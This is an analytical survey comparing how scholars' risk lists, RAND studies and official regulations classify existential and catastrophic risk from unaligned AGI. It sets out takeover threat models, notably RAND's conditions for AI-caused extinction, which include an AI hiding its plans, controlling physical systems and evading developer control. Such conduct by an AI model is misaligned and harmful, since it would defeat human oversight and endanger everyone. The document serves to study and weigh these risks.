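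Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it with working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because we know from experience why people miss parties and have no such experience with superhuman AI.

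## How scholars' lists of existential risks treat AGI

Scholars listed machines among possible causes of catastrophe long before Carlsmith or Vold and Harris broke the argument into premises. The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) includes computers among many threats to human survival, alongside nuclear war, disease and physics experiments. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gives civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100, but he worries most about terrorists or careless scientists with access to biotechnology. The judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), considers superintelligent robots that might turn on people, but the four dangers he analyses in detail are asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism.

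Later lists usually give AI its own entry, and several put it first. But they differ in what they count and in what the AI entry covers, so two scholars who both list AI may worry about different things.

### Bostrom's bangs and shrieks

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four categories according to what would happen to humanity. These categories rely on the idea of a posthuman civilisation, roughly one with abilities far beyond those of people today. Bostrom replaced them with four outcomes in his 2013 paper.

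- Bangs: Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman.
- Shrieks: a posthuman civilisation arises, but it achieves only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value.

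Bostrom ranks the bangs roughly by how likely he thinks each is to cause extinction. He puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, ahead of engineered viruses, nanotechnology accidents, unforeseen dangers, physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it does so by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

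Bostrom's entry is close to what people now call unaligned superintelligence, but he imagines programmers writing the wrong goals into a machine, whereas developers today mostly train systems and hope that the right goals result. He also assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to kill everyone, a claim that critics dispute.

The same mistake appears again as "flawed superintelligence", second among the shrieks. It is listed twice because the categories sort risks by outcome. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might kill everyone, which is a bang, or it might take over and leave a civilisation that achieves very little of what it could have, which is a shriek. Nuclear war could also fall into two categories, since it might kill everyone, a bang, or leave survivors who never rebuild modern civilisation, a crunch.

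The boundary between the two AI entries is not entirely clear. The machine in Bostrom's example is intelligent and from Earth, so the example may not be a bang by his definition of humanity. He counts both outcomes as existential, but the boundary affects the ranking. Fourth place covers only the chance that badly programmed superintelligence causes extinction. He thinks the shrieks have substantial probability too, so his total for AI might well deserve a higher place.

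Bostrom lists two other shrieks that involve advanced minds in computers. In one, somebody copies a human brain into a computer, and the resulting mind improves itself until it can dominate everyone else. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to impose the group's values on the world. Because that superintelligence would be perfectly obedient, he files the danger under repressive global regimes rather than flawed superintelligence.

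Bostrom leaves some hazards out of the bangs because he thinks they are too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. These include supernovae, solar flares, supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, black hole mergers, loss of biodiversity, air pollution, a gradual decline in human fertility and religious doomsdays. Yet he includes physics disasters, such as an accelerator experiment that creates a small black hole, even though he says these seem impossible under the best current theories. His main reason is that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so there may be more realistic disasters that nobody has thought of. That seems to justify an entry for unforeseen dangers, which he already has.

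It's hard to say how probable a hazard has to be to get on Bostrom's list. He gives no separate figure for AI and describes his ranking as a basis for discussion. The only number he commits to is for all existential disasters together, which he thinks it would be misguided to put below 25%. He also warns that films and novels may distort people's sense of what is plausible. This could bias estimates for AI in either direction. People may take a war against robots too seriously because it makes a good story, and may be too quick to dismiss a machine that kills everyone without warning because it doesn't.

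### Twelve risks with "infinite" impact

The Global Challenges Foundation published a more formal list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). It covers risks that could have an "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. An AI takeover that left everyone comfortable wouldn't qualify, no matter how much of the universe people lost.

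Some literature must also suggest that a risk's impact could be that large, and people must be able to affect its probability or consequences. Pamlin and Armstrong searched academic publications, compared the results with the priorities of organisations in the field, and held two workshops with experts. The workshops added one risk, the collapse of the global economic or social system, and removed none. The list leaves out tsunamis because their impact is too limited, population growth because other entries already cover its effects, and nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could do anything about them.

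Pamlin and Armstrong list AI as an "emerging" risk, together with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences. The entry is titled "Artificial Intelligence", but most of it concerns extremely intelligent machines that would be hard to control. They expect such a machine to increase its own intelligence and acquire as many resources as it can, almost regardless of its original goal. If that goal gives no weight to human survival, they think the machine will be driven to build a world without humans. This is a strong form of instrumental convergence, and anyone persuaded by Gallow's criticism will think it too strong.

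*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* calls AI a unique risk because it is more likely to cause extinction than some lesser harm. Most of the other risks are more likely to cause the lesser harm, so the report distinguishes an "infinite impact", meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, from a "threshold", a disaster big enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. A nuclear war, for example, might cause famine and the collapse of governments without killing everybody.

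This affects the probabilities, which are for the next 100 years (200 for climate change). AI's range is 0–10%, both for reaching the threshold and for an infinite impact. Among the other risks with estimates, the highest figures are 5% for the threshold and 0.1% for an infinite impact. At the top of its range, AI is therefore twice as likely as any of these to reach the threshold and 100 times as likely to have an infinite impact.

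Pamlin and Armstrong put the risk from AI at between 0% and 10%. That range is compatible with nearly everything people say about AI, including that the risk is science fiction, so it can't be used to rank AI against other risks. They call their estimates placeholders and hope that others will improve them.

Besides unaligned AGI, the AI entry covers AI-enabled warfare and the dangers of any technologies that AI might invent. It also covers whole brain emulations (digital copies of human brains), and suggests that these might be safer because they would have human minds. It adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could help with most of the other eleven risks. So the 0–10% can't be an estimate of only the danger from inventing AGI before alignment is solved.

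Pamlin and Armstrong wrote that the twelve risks on their list threaten "civilisation". They say that none is likely to have an infinite impact directly and that some physically can't. News coverage made the list sound more extreme. Common Dreams, for example, wrote in the headline of *This is How the World Ends* that the risks "Threaten Human Existence".

### Ord's probabilities

Toby Ord's list in *The Precipice* (2020) has the entry closest to the subject here, "unaligned artificial intelligence", and puts it first. He estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

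| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and he thinks AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Most of the remaining risk comes from unforeseen dangers and other technologies.

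His estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is low mainly because he thinks people would probably survive one, not because he thinks such a war is very unlikely. Even after a severe nuclear winter, he expects that places such as New Zealand would have enough survivors to repopulate the Earth. An asteroid that killed half of humanity would be outside his main concern for the same reason. AI ranks first partly because it might also kill the survivors, and remote islands offer much less protection from an AI that is looking for them.

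Ord's one in ten is an overall probability. It doesn't assume that anybody builds AGI. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance this century of AI that can outperform people at almost every task. If nearly all the danger comes from AI of that kind, the chance of catastrophe given that it arrives is about 20%:

0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20

Even this includes futures in which researchers solve alignment in time. If they had an even chance of doing so, and success removed the danger completely, the chance of catastrophe from AGI that arrives with alignment unsolved would be:

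0.10 ÷ (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.40

The even chance is made up, but the calculation shows that one in ten is probably well below the risk Ord would assign to AGI built before alignment is solved.

His estimates also allow for the efforts people are likely to make as the dangers become more obvious, and he says they would have been substantially higher otherwise. So someone who agrees with him except in thinking that governments will do nothing about AI should expect more than a 10% risk. The figures date from 2020, before the release of the systems that now dominate the debate.

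Ord used different methods for different rows. For natural hazards he could use humanity's record of survival. Our species has existed for at least 1,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving that long would be tiny:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

If the natural risk of extinction were one in 10,000 per century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. Humanity's survival is therefore good evidence that natural risks are small. But Bostrom points out that nobody is around to observe a planet where intelligent life never evolved. Even if disasters sterilised nearly every planet like Earth, observers on the exceptions would still find a reassuring history. In any case, a record of 1,000 centuries without computers is little evidence about the risk from AI.

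Ord relied on judgement to estimate the risk from AI. For an unprecedented danger, he prefers to start with a number that reflects his overall impression and adjust it in light of the evidence, rather than start with an extremely small probability and raise it only when there is a lot of hard evidence. He accepts that the arguments about AI are "far from watertight" and that the starting point matters when evidence is scarce.

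This method is reasonable, but the resulting one in ten mostly reflects how worrying Ord finds the situation. A careful sceptic who started at one in a million could read the same arguments and reach a much lower estimate. The table makes the estimates for natural pandemics and AI look like measurements on the same scale, but only the pandemic estimate is based on a long record.

### Four horsemen, extinction and grand challenges

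Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, compare four risks: solar flares and other space weather, supervolcanoes, high-mortality pandemics, and "misaligned artificial intelligence". They think each has a non-trivial probability and could cause a disaster far bigger than Covid or the 2008 financial crisis, possibly close to extinction. They conclude that AI most likely poses the highest existential risk of the four and that its dynamics are the hardest to predict.

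These two findings are slightly in tension. If AI is the hazard whose course is hardest to predict, its rank should be the least certain. That difficulty is a good reason not to rule out a very high risk, but it also makes a very low one hard to rule out. First place also means less here than it does for Ord, because the list has only four items and leaves out nuclear war and climate change.

Scholars do not agree on which risks besides AI belong on these lists. Bostrom left solar flares and supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to end the world, but 20 years later they made up half of Noy and Uher's list. Noy and Uher also suggest that AI might reduce other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If so, a complete assessment of AI would need to subtract the disasters it prevents, which neither Ord's table nor theirs includes.

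Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, covers causes of extinction that academic researchers consider plausible. It divides them into external threats, such as asteroids, and threats that people create, such as advanced AI, and gives expert judgements of their likelihood where these exist. Its subject is narrower than Ord's because it covers only extinction. The review includes dangers that other researchers take seriously, so AI's inclusion is evidence of what those researchers think but doesn't add a separate argument that AI is a threat.

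In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse instead list "grand challenges", a broader category than existential risk. These are developments that could make the future go much better or worse depending on how people handle them. They need not threaten extinction, or be threats at all. The list includes AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that use AI to stay in power, races to claim resources in space, and the treatment of digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. It also includes opportunities, such as using AI to help people make better decisions together.

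Most of these challenges would remain even if AI systems did exactly what their developers wanted. An aligned AI could help a dictator or design a new weapon, and it might be a digital being that people mistreat. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that preparing for AGI involves much more than alignment, though they don't deny that unaligned AGI is dangerous. If their list is right, inventing AGI before alignment is solved is only one of the ways AGI could go badly wrong.

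### A list without unaligned AGI

In December 2025 the Global Challenges Foundation, which had published the list of twelve risks in 2015, released a list of only five. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and "artificial intelligence (AI) in military decision-making". The new AI entry is entirely about warfare, which the 2015 entry mentioned in passing.

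Garcia's *AI in military decision-making* describes decision support systems, which analyse battlefield data and recommend actions to commanders. They can be much faster than human analysts, but this leaves people less time to think. In a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders might feel forced to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. The systems can also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data, which an enemy may deliberately create.

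According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, the most serious long-term risk is the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. A false alarm from an early warning system could start a war. AI might also make a country less confident that its weapons would survive a first strike, which would weaken deterrence.

All of this could happen without AGI, power-seeking AI or even misalignment. Two reliable systems, each doing exactly what its own side wants, could still speed up a crisis until nobody had time to stop it. The foundation warns that humans might start an escalation they can't control and be left watching it. Alignment research would do little to prevent this loss of control. Garcia instead recommends international agreements, transparency and legal accountability.

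In *Forward*, the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Orback presents the five risks as today's most threatening global catastrophic risks to human life. The foreword, AI chapter and conclusion contain no explanation for leaving out unaligned AGI. Readers can't tell from these sections whether the foundation considered the danger and rejected it, so it would be a mistake to cite the report as an argument against including AGI on a list of existential risks.

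The Global Challenges Foundation's definition of a global catastrophic risk can't explain the omission either. It requires only that the risk could endanger a large share of the world's people, on more than one continent, and an AI that killed everyone would meet both conditions.

### Why the lists differ

| List | What it enumerates | What gets an item on | AI entry | Place of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
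| Bostrom | Ways to go extinct or permanently lose most potential | Not seeming too unlikely to cause such an outcome | "Badly programmed superintelligence"; "flawed superintelligence" | Fourth among bangs, second among shrieks |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Risks of extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Support in the literature, and people can affect the risk | "Artificial Intelligence" | 0–10%, so no clear rank |
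| Ord | Existential risks over the next century | A possible path to existential catastrophe | "Unaligned artificial intelligence" | First, at 1 in 10 |
| *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* | Four catastrophic risks | Non-trivial probability and near-extinction potential | "Misaligned artificial intelligence" | Most likely first |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Causes of human extinction | Plausible according to the academic literature | Advanced AI | Reports experts' judgements |
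| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Challenges and opportunities from an intelligence explosion | Could greatly change how the future goes | AI takeover, beside other AI-driven challenges | One of several challenges |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Global catastrophic risks | Can threaten a large part of humanity | AI in military decision-making | One of five |

Definitions account for some of these differences. Bostrom leaves damage to biodiversity off his list because he thinks humanity could endure it, but it can appear on a list that only requires a threat to many lives. Definitions also determine which AI takeovers count. A future in which humans live pleasantly but achieve almost nothing could be what Bostrom calls a shriek, but it is neither extinction nor a collapse into great suffering. An AI that killed everyone and left nothing of value, however, would meet every definition in the table,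 so definitions can't explain much of the disagreement about where unaligned AGI belongs.

Evidence explains more of the variation among natural hazards. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. Bostrom says that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and that an object would probably have to be at least that big to cause extinction. The asteroid that gets most attention in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* is about 60 metres wide. Astronomers briefly gave it a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. An impact could have caused severe damage up to 80 kilometres away, which would be terrible for a city but would barely affect humanity as a whole.

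Scholars have no similar record for AGI, so they have to rely on arguments, and an argument that seems compelling at one time may not seem so later. In 2002, Bostrom considered nanotechnology the most likely cause of extinction. Neither of the two short lists, Noy and Uher's and the foundation's latest, includes it. Scholars could also drop AI from their lists, but AI has advanced very quickly since 2002, while nobody has come close to building the self-replicating nanobots Bostrom described.

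The agreement among the lists that name unaligned AI is also weaker evidence than it appears. Armstrong and Ord both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Pamlin and Armstrong thank Bostrom for his important role in their project and name Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh as contributors. These scholars read each other's work and discussed it at the same workshops. They may all be right, but three lists from colleagues shouldn't count as three independent assessments. A list that put AI first would be much stronger evidence if it came from people who had never encountered Bostrom's arguments.

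Finally, a list can omit a risk because of the list's purpose rather than the risk's probability. Pamlin and Armstrong left gamma-ray bursts off their list of twelve because they wanted to encourage action, and no action would help against a burst. AI easily meets the same criterion, since people are choosing whether and how to build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise omit asteroid strikes because an intelligence explosion wouldn't cause them.

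## How governments and international bodies classify it

A government's list of risks, unlike a scholar's, can oblige officials to act. In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

This definition covers an AI takeover in which everybody dies, even if the AI's successors flourish. It leaves out permanent subjection to AI, which Bostrom and Ord would count because it destroys nearly all of humanity's potential.

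Such an outcome would fall under the Act's other category, global catastrophic risk, which covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This category also includes disasters from which humanity could recover within a few decades, so the Act groups a permanent AI dictatorship with a very bad pandemic rather than with extinction.

The Act doesn't mention AI by name. Its examples of "global catastrophic and existential threats" are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Unaligned AGI would presumably be an accidental threat of this kind, and an obedient AGI used by a dictator would be an intentional one. However, a threat qualifies if it could destroy critical infrastructure, even if it doesn't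 endanger human existence. An earlier Senate version of the bill required significant harm to civilization on a global scale, the destruction of civilization, or human extinction.

### RAND's six hazards

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these risks every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall in the next decade. The Secretary must estimate the likelihood and consequences of individual threats only where this is "reasonably feasible and credible".

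The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, an American research organisation, to carry out the first assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
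| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear for past eruptions, limited for timing and global effects |

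Willis and colleagues interpret the Act broadly. They point out that even "extinction" is ambiguous, since some researchers use it for any fall in population below 5,000. People also disagree about whether humanity would continue if everyone lost free will or uploaded their minds to computers. The assessment therefore covers wellbeing and the stability of institutions as well as deaths, so it can include an AI takeover that people survive.

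RAND's chapter on AI divides the harm into nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, disrupted institutions and disempowerment. In the first three, AI makes a familiar danger worse. Disempowerment is the closest to what people fear from unaligned AGI. The assessment also lists "Unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks in a chart comparing hazards by geographic reach and quality of evidence.

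Willis and colleagues give no probability for an AI catastrophe. They say the likelihood depends on many things, including people's decisions about AI safety and use. They expect global catastrophic risk as a whole to increase over the next decade, and think human activities are making AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. But they are too uncertain about AI to say with confidence how much its risk will change.

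The missing number is a weak reason to exclude AI from the list. The range for nuclear war, from negligible to over 80%, is hardly more useful, and it doesn't justify excluding nuclear war. AI differs more from nuclear war in what we know about the consequences. People have exploded nuclear weapons and measured the effects, but nobody has observed an unaligned AGI trying to take over the world.

This ignorance also limits what governments can plan for. Willis and colleagues list options for AI that include pausing development until there are safety protocols, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and retaining the ability to roll systems back. For nuclear war, they also list ways to recover, such as stockpiling food and medicine, but for AI they mark response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. A recovery plan would also be hard to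 write for a disaster that might leave no survivors or leave the AI in control.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

A second RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considers only extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, but not whether it would want to.

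The team looked at three methods. The first was nuclear war, which they think would probably not cause extinction even if an AI launched every one of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. There are too few warheads to target everybody or irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Engineered diseases are more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of eight billion, the death rate would have to exceed 99.99993%. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly, though it would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

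Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

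Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to get help from humans and hide its plans for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed.

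He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The study therefore makes extinction look difficult to cause but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't show how likely extinction is, because that depends partly on what goals AI systems will have.

The first condition is the most doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for a campaign of engineered plagues. But the AI in Russell's ocean example suffocates everyone without aiming to kill anyone. An AI that ran most of the world's industry might likewise release the greenhouse gases in the team's scenario as a by-product of pursuing another goal. It would still need control of the factories and the ability to manage without people, but not the goal of extinction.

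Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study gets the order of events wrong. An AI might take control of the world first and kill everyone later, when nobody could stop it. It would no longer need to hide, and it could take as long as it liked to find the last isolated villages. This is a good answer to the claim that humans are too dispersed to exterminate, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control. The difficult question is whether it could, which the RAND study doesn't address.

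How much this objection matters depends on the definition of existential risk. For Bostrom or Ord, a permanent loss of control that ruined humanity's prospects would already be an existential catastrophe, so nobody would need to explain how an AI could kill everyone. Under the Act, an outcome is existential only if everyone dies, so Vermeer's obstacles matter a great deal.

Vermeer rejects the conclusion that people should stop developing AI. He thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain danger. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The first three measures would help even if the threat came from humans, but they would do little about an AI takeover that people survived.

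### Loss of control in rules and reports

Many official documents, as well as RAND's more recent work, refer to catastrophic or systemic risks from AI and avoid the term "existential risk". In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which measures would best reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper gives cyberattacks, misuse of bioweapons and loss of human control as examples of catastrophic harms.

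The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has also started to cover these subjects. With the International Science Council, it commissioned Sundaram and Mani (2025), *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, as an introduction to these risks and their governance. Willis and colleagues quote the office's definition of existential risk, which includes "either human extinction or the irreversible end of development". This definition is broader than the American one and would cover an outcome in which AI kept people alive but permanently stopped them from developing.

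Willis and colleagues also cite a paper submitted to the same UN office that sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They observe that cancer kills about 10 million people every year, so the definition seems meant for new and sudden events. It could therefore exclude a gradual loss of control to AI, particularly if few people died.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is one of the clearest official documents on loss of control of AI. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four "systemic risks": loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code describes loss of control as humans losing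 the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as a possible cause.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market or society, and can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so the code covers failures that could lead to an existential catastrophe as well as much smaller ones. Companies decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

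California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as evading the control of its developer or user.

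The UN paper's threshold of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's 50. California's lower threshold is reasonable because the law is meant to prevent accidents long before they threaten humanity. The law's weakness is that it requires a single incident, so it might not apply if people gradually handed over all the important decisions to AI and could never take them back.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary reliability failures. It uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread AI use, such as changes in the labour market, which differs from the EU's use of the term. The report sets no threshold of harm. When it came out in February 2026, it assessed that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause an irreversible loss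 of control, but that they were improving in relevant ways. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is.

The World Economic Forum asks experts and leaders to rate a fixed list of global risks by severity. Willis and colleagues report that the 2023 edition of its *Global Risks Report* defined a global risk as one that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. The 2026 edition lists AI as "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", an entry broad enough to include both unemployment and human extinction. The entry ranks 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Because respondents rate a single entry for AI, the ranking doesn't show how many of them are worried about losing control of it.

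The UK's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers acute risks, meaning emergencies that might require a response within the next few years. It has no entry for loss of control over AI. The 2023 edition listed AI separately as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and gave misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of possible harms. The government has since moved chronic risks out of the register.

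| Document | Is loss of control named? | Category | Threshold of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK National Risk Register 2025 | No entry | Chronic risks, including AI, are treated separately | Top impact score starts above 1,000 deaths |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Systemic risk | Significant effect on the EU market or society |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, as a model evading control | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
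| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes | Malfunction | None |
| Global Risks Report 2026 | Not as a separate entry | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | A significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources |

All of these thresholds are far below the loss of most of humanity's future. The EU and California regulate loss of control, but this isn't evidence that they consider it an existential risk, because a model that escaped its developer's control and caused a deadly chemical leak would be enough to justify either rule.

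### What a risk register is for

The UK government scores each risk in its register from one to five on both likelihood and impact. It assesses deliberate attacks over the next two years and other risks over the next five. For each risk, officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after discounting the very unlikely ones. Anyone who considers human extinction from AI very unlikely would therefore exclude it before scoring.

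The impact scale also has a ceiling. Any disaster that kills more than 1,000 people in the UK gets the top score for deaths, whether it kills 1,500 or everybody. Suppose there is a 10% chance, spread evenly over the next century, that an AI kills everyone. The chance over five years is:

1 − 0.9^(5/100) ≈ 0.5%

With a population of 69 million, that is about 360,000 expected British deaths. A disaster with a 20% chance of killing 2,000 people in the same period has an expected death toll of 400. Both get five for impact, but the smaller disaster gets four for likelihood and the AI takeover gets two, so the smaller one looks more urgent even though its expected death toll is about 900 times lower. The figures for the two disasters are invented, but any scale with a maximum score can have this effect.

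The other end of the likelihood scale has a similar problem, because everything with less than a 0.2% chance scores one. By the figures that Willis and colleagues use, the chance of a supereruption somewhere in the world in the next five years is about one in 3,000, while the chance of an impact by an asteroid three kilometres wide is one in two million. Both score one, although the eruption is more than 600 times as likely.

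For AI, the short time horizon may matter more than the scales. The danger depends on when somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system, so it isn't spread evenly over the century. If that is ten years away, a five-year register can correctly score the risk as close to zero for the next several years. By the time AGI is within the five-year window, it may be too late to solve alignment or negotiate an international agreement. In the World Economic Forum's rankings, AI rises 25 places when the horizon changes from two years to ten.

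Unlike floods, an AI takeover also has no past cases that officials could use to score it. Willis and colleagues explain in their assessment why they don't focus on probabilities. If the Home Office or the Cabinet Office had to score AI takeover on a five-point scale anyway, readers might assume that the score was as reliable as the one for floods.

Still, there are good reasons to leave the register as it is. It mainly serves people who prepare for emergencies, such as hospital managers, water companies and local councils. They can buy generators and practise evacuations, but they can't align an AGI, and even RAND's researchers had nothing to suggest for response and recovery. If the register included a risk its readers could do nothing about, they would probably just start skipping entries.

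Removing the ceiling on impact would cause problems too. If officials ranked risks by expected deaths, a tiny probability of extinction would outrank almost every flood and heatwave, and the ranking would depend mostly on guesses about those probabilities. Willis and colleagues quote a warning from Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković that it would be perverse for research on possible catastrophes to distract people from the ones already happening. A five-year horizon also makes it easier to check whether forecasts were accurate.

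The best solution is probably to keep the register and assess extreme risks outside it. *Managing Global Catastrophic Risks*, a report from the Cambridge University research centre CSER, recommends that governments improve their analysis of possible futures and their scientific capacity as well as their ordinary risk management. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans only where the evidence is adequate, and more research where it isn't. The American Act, which provides for 30-year estimates and explicitly includes very unlikely threats, already separates long-term assessment from emergency planning.

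However, a report every ten years is too infrequent for AI. The first was due in December 2023, so the next isn't due until 2033. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, somebody will have built it well before then.

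## One entry, several entries or a risk factor

Ord's table and RAND's assessment each give AI its own row, next to nuclear war and pandemics. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues describe this as the usual approach in early work on existential risk, which assessed large hazards one at a time. Critics found it too simple. The damage a volcano does, for example, depends on how many people live nearby, how much food they have stored and how their government responds. Some researchers therefore divide a risk into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response.

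Unaligned AGI might ruin the future by itself, which would make it a hazard like an asteroid. It might mainly make war, engineered pandemics or tyranny more likely, which would make it a risk factor. Or it might be part of a slow process in which humanity loses its future without any single catastrophic event. All three could be true, but each leads to a different list of existential risks.

### A direct hazard

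Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the traditional picture "decisive" AI risk. In this picture, a misaligned superintelligence is the single source of an abrupt, large-scale disaster after which humanity dies out or never recovers. It can reach finance, factories and power stations quickly because they all depend on the same networks. It also faces no natural checks like the starvation that limits predators when they eat too much of their prey. A paperclip maximiser that acquires more computers gets better at acquiring the next ones.

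Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that once somebody releases a model that has the goal of disempowering humanity and enough power to do it, social arrangements will make little difference. If AI risk is like this, a single entry makes sense. Everyone would be exposed and no response would work, so there would be little to gain from separating the hazard from exposure, vulnerability and response.

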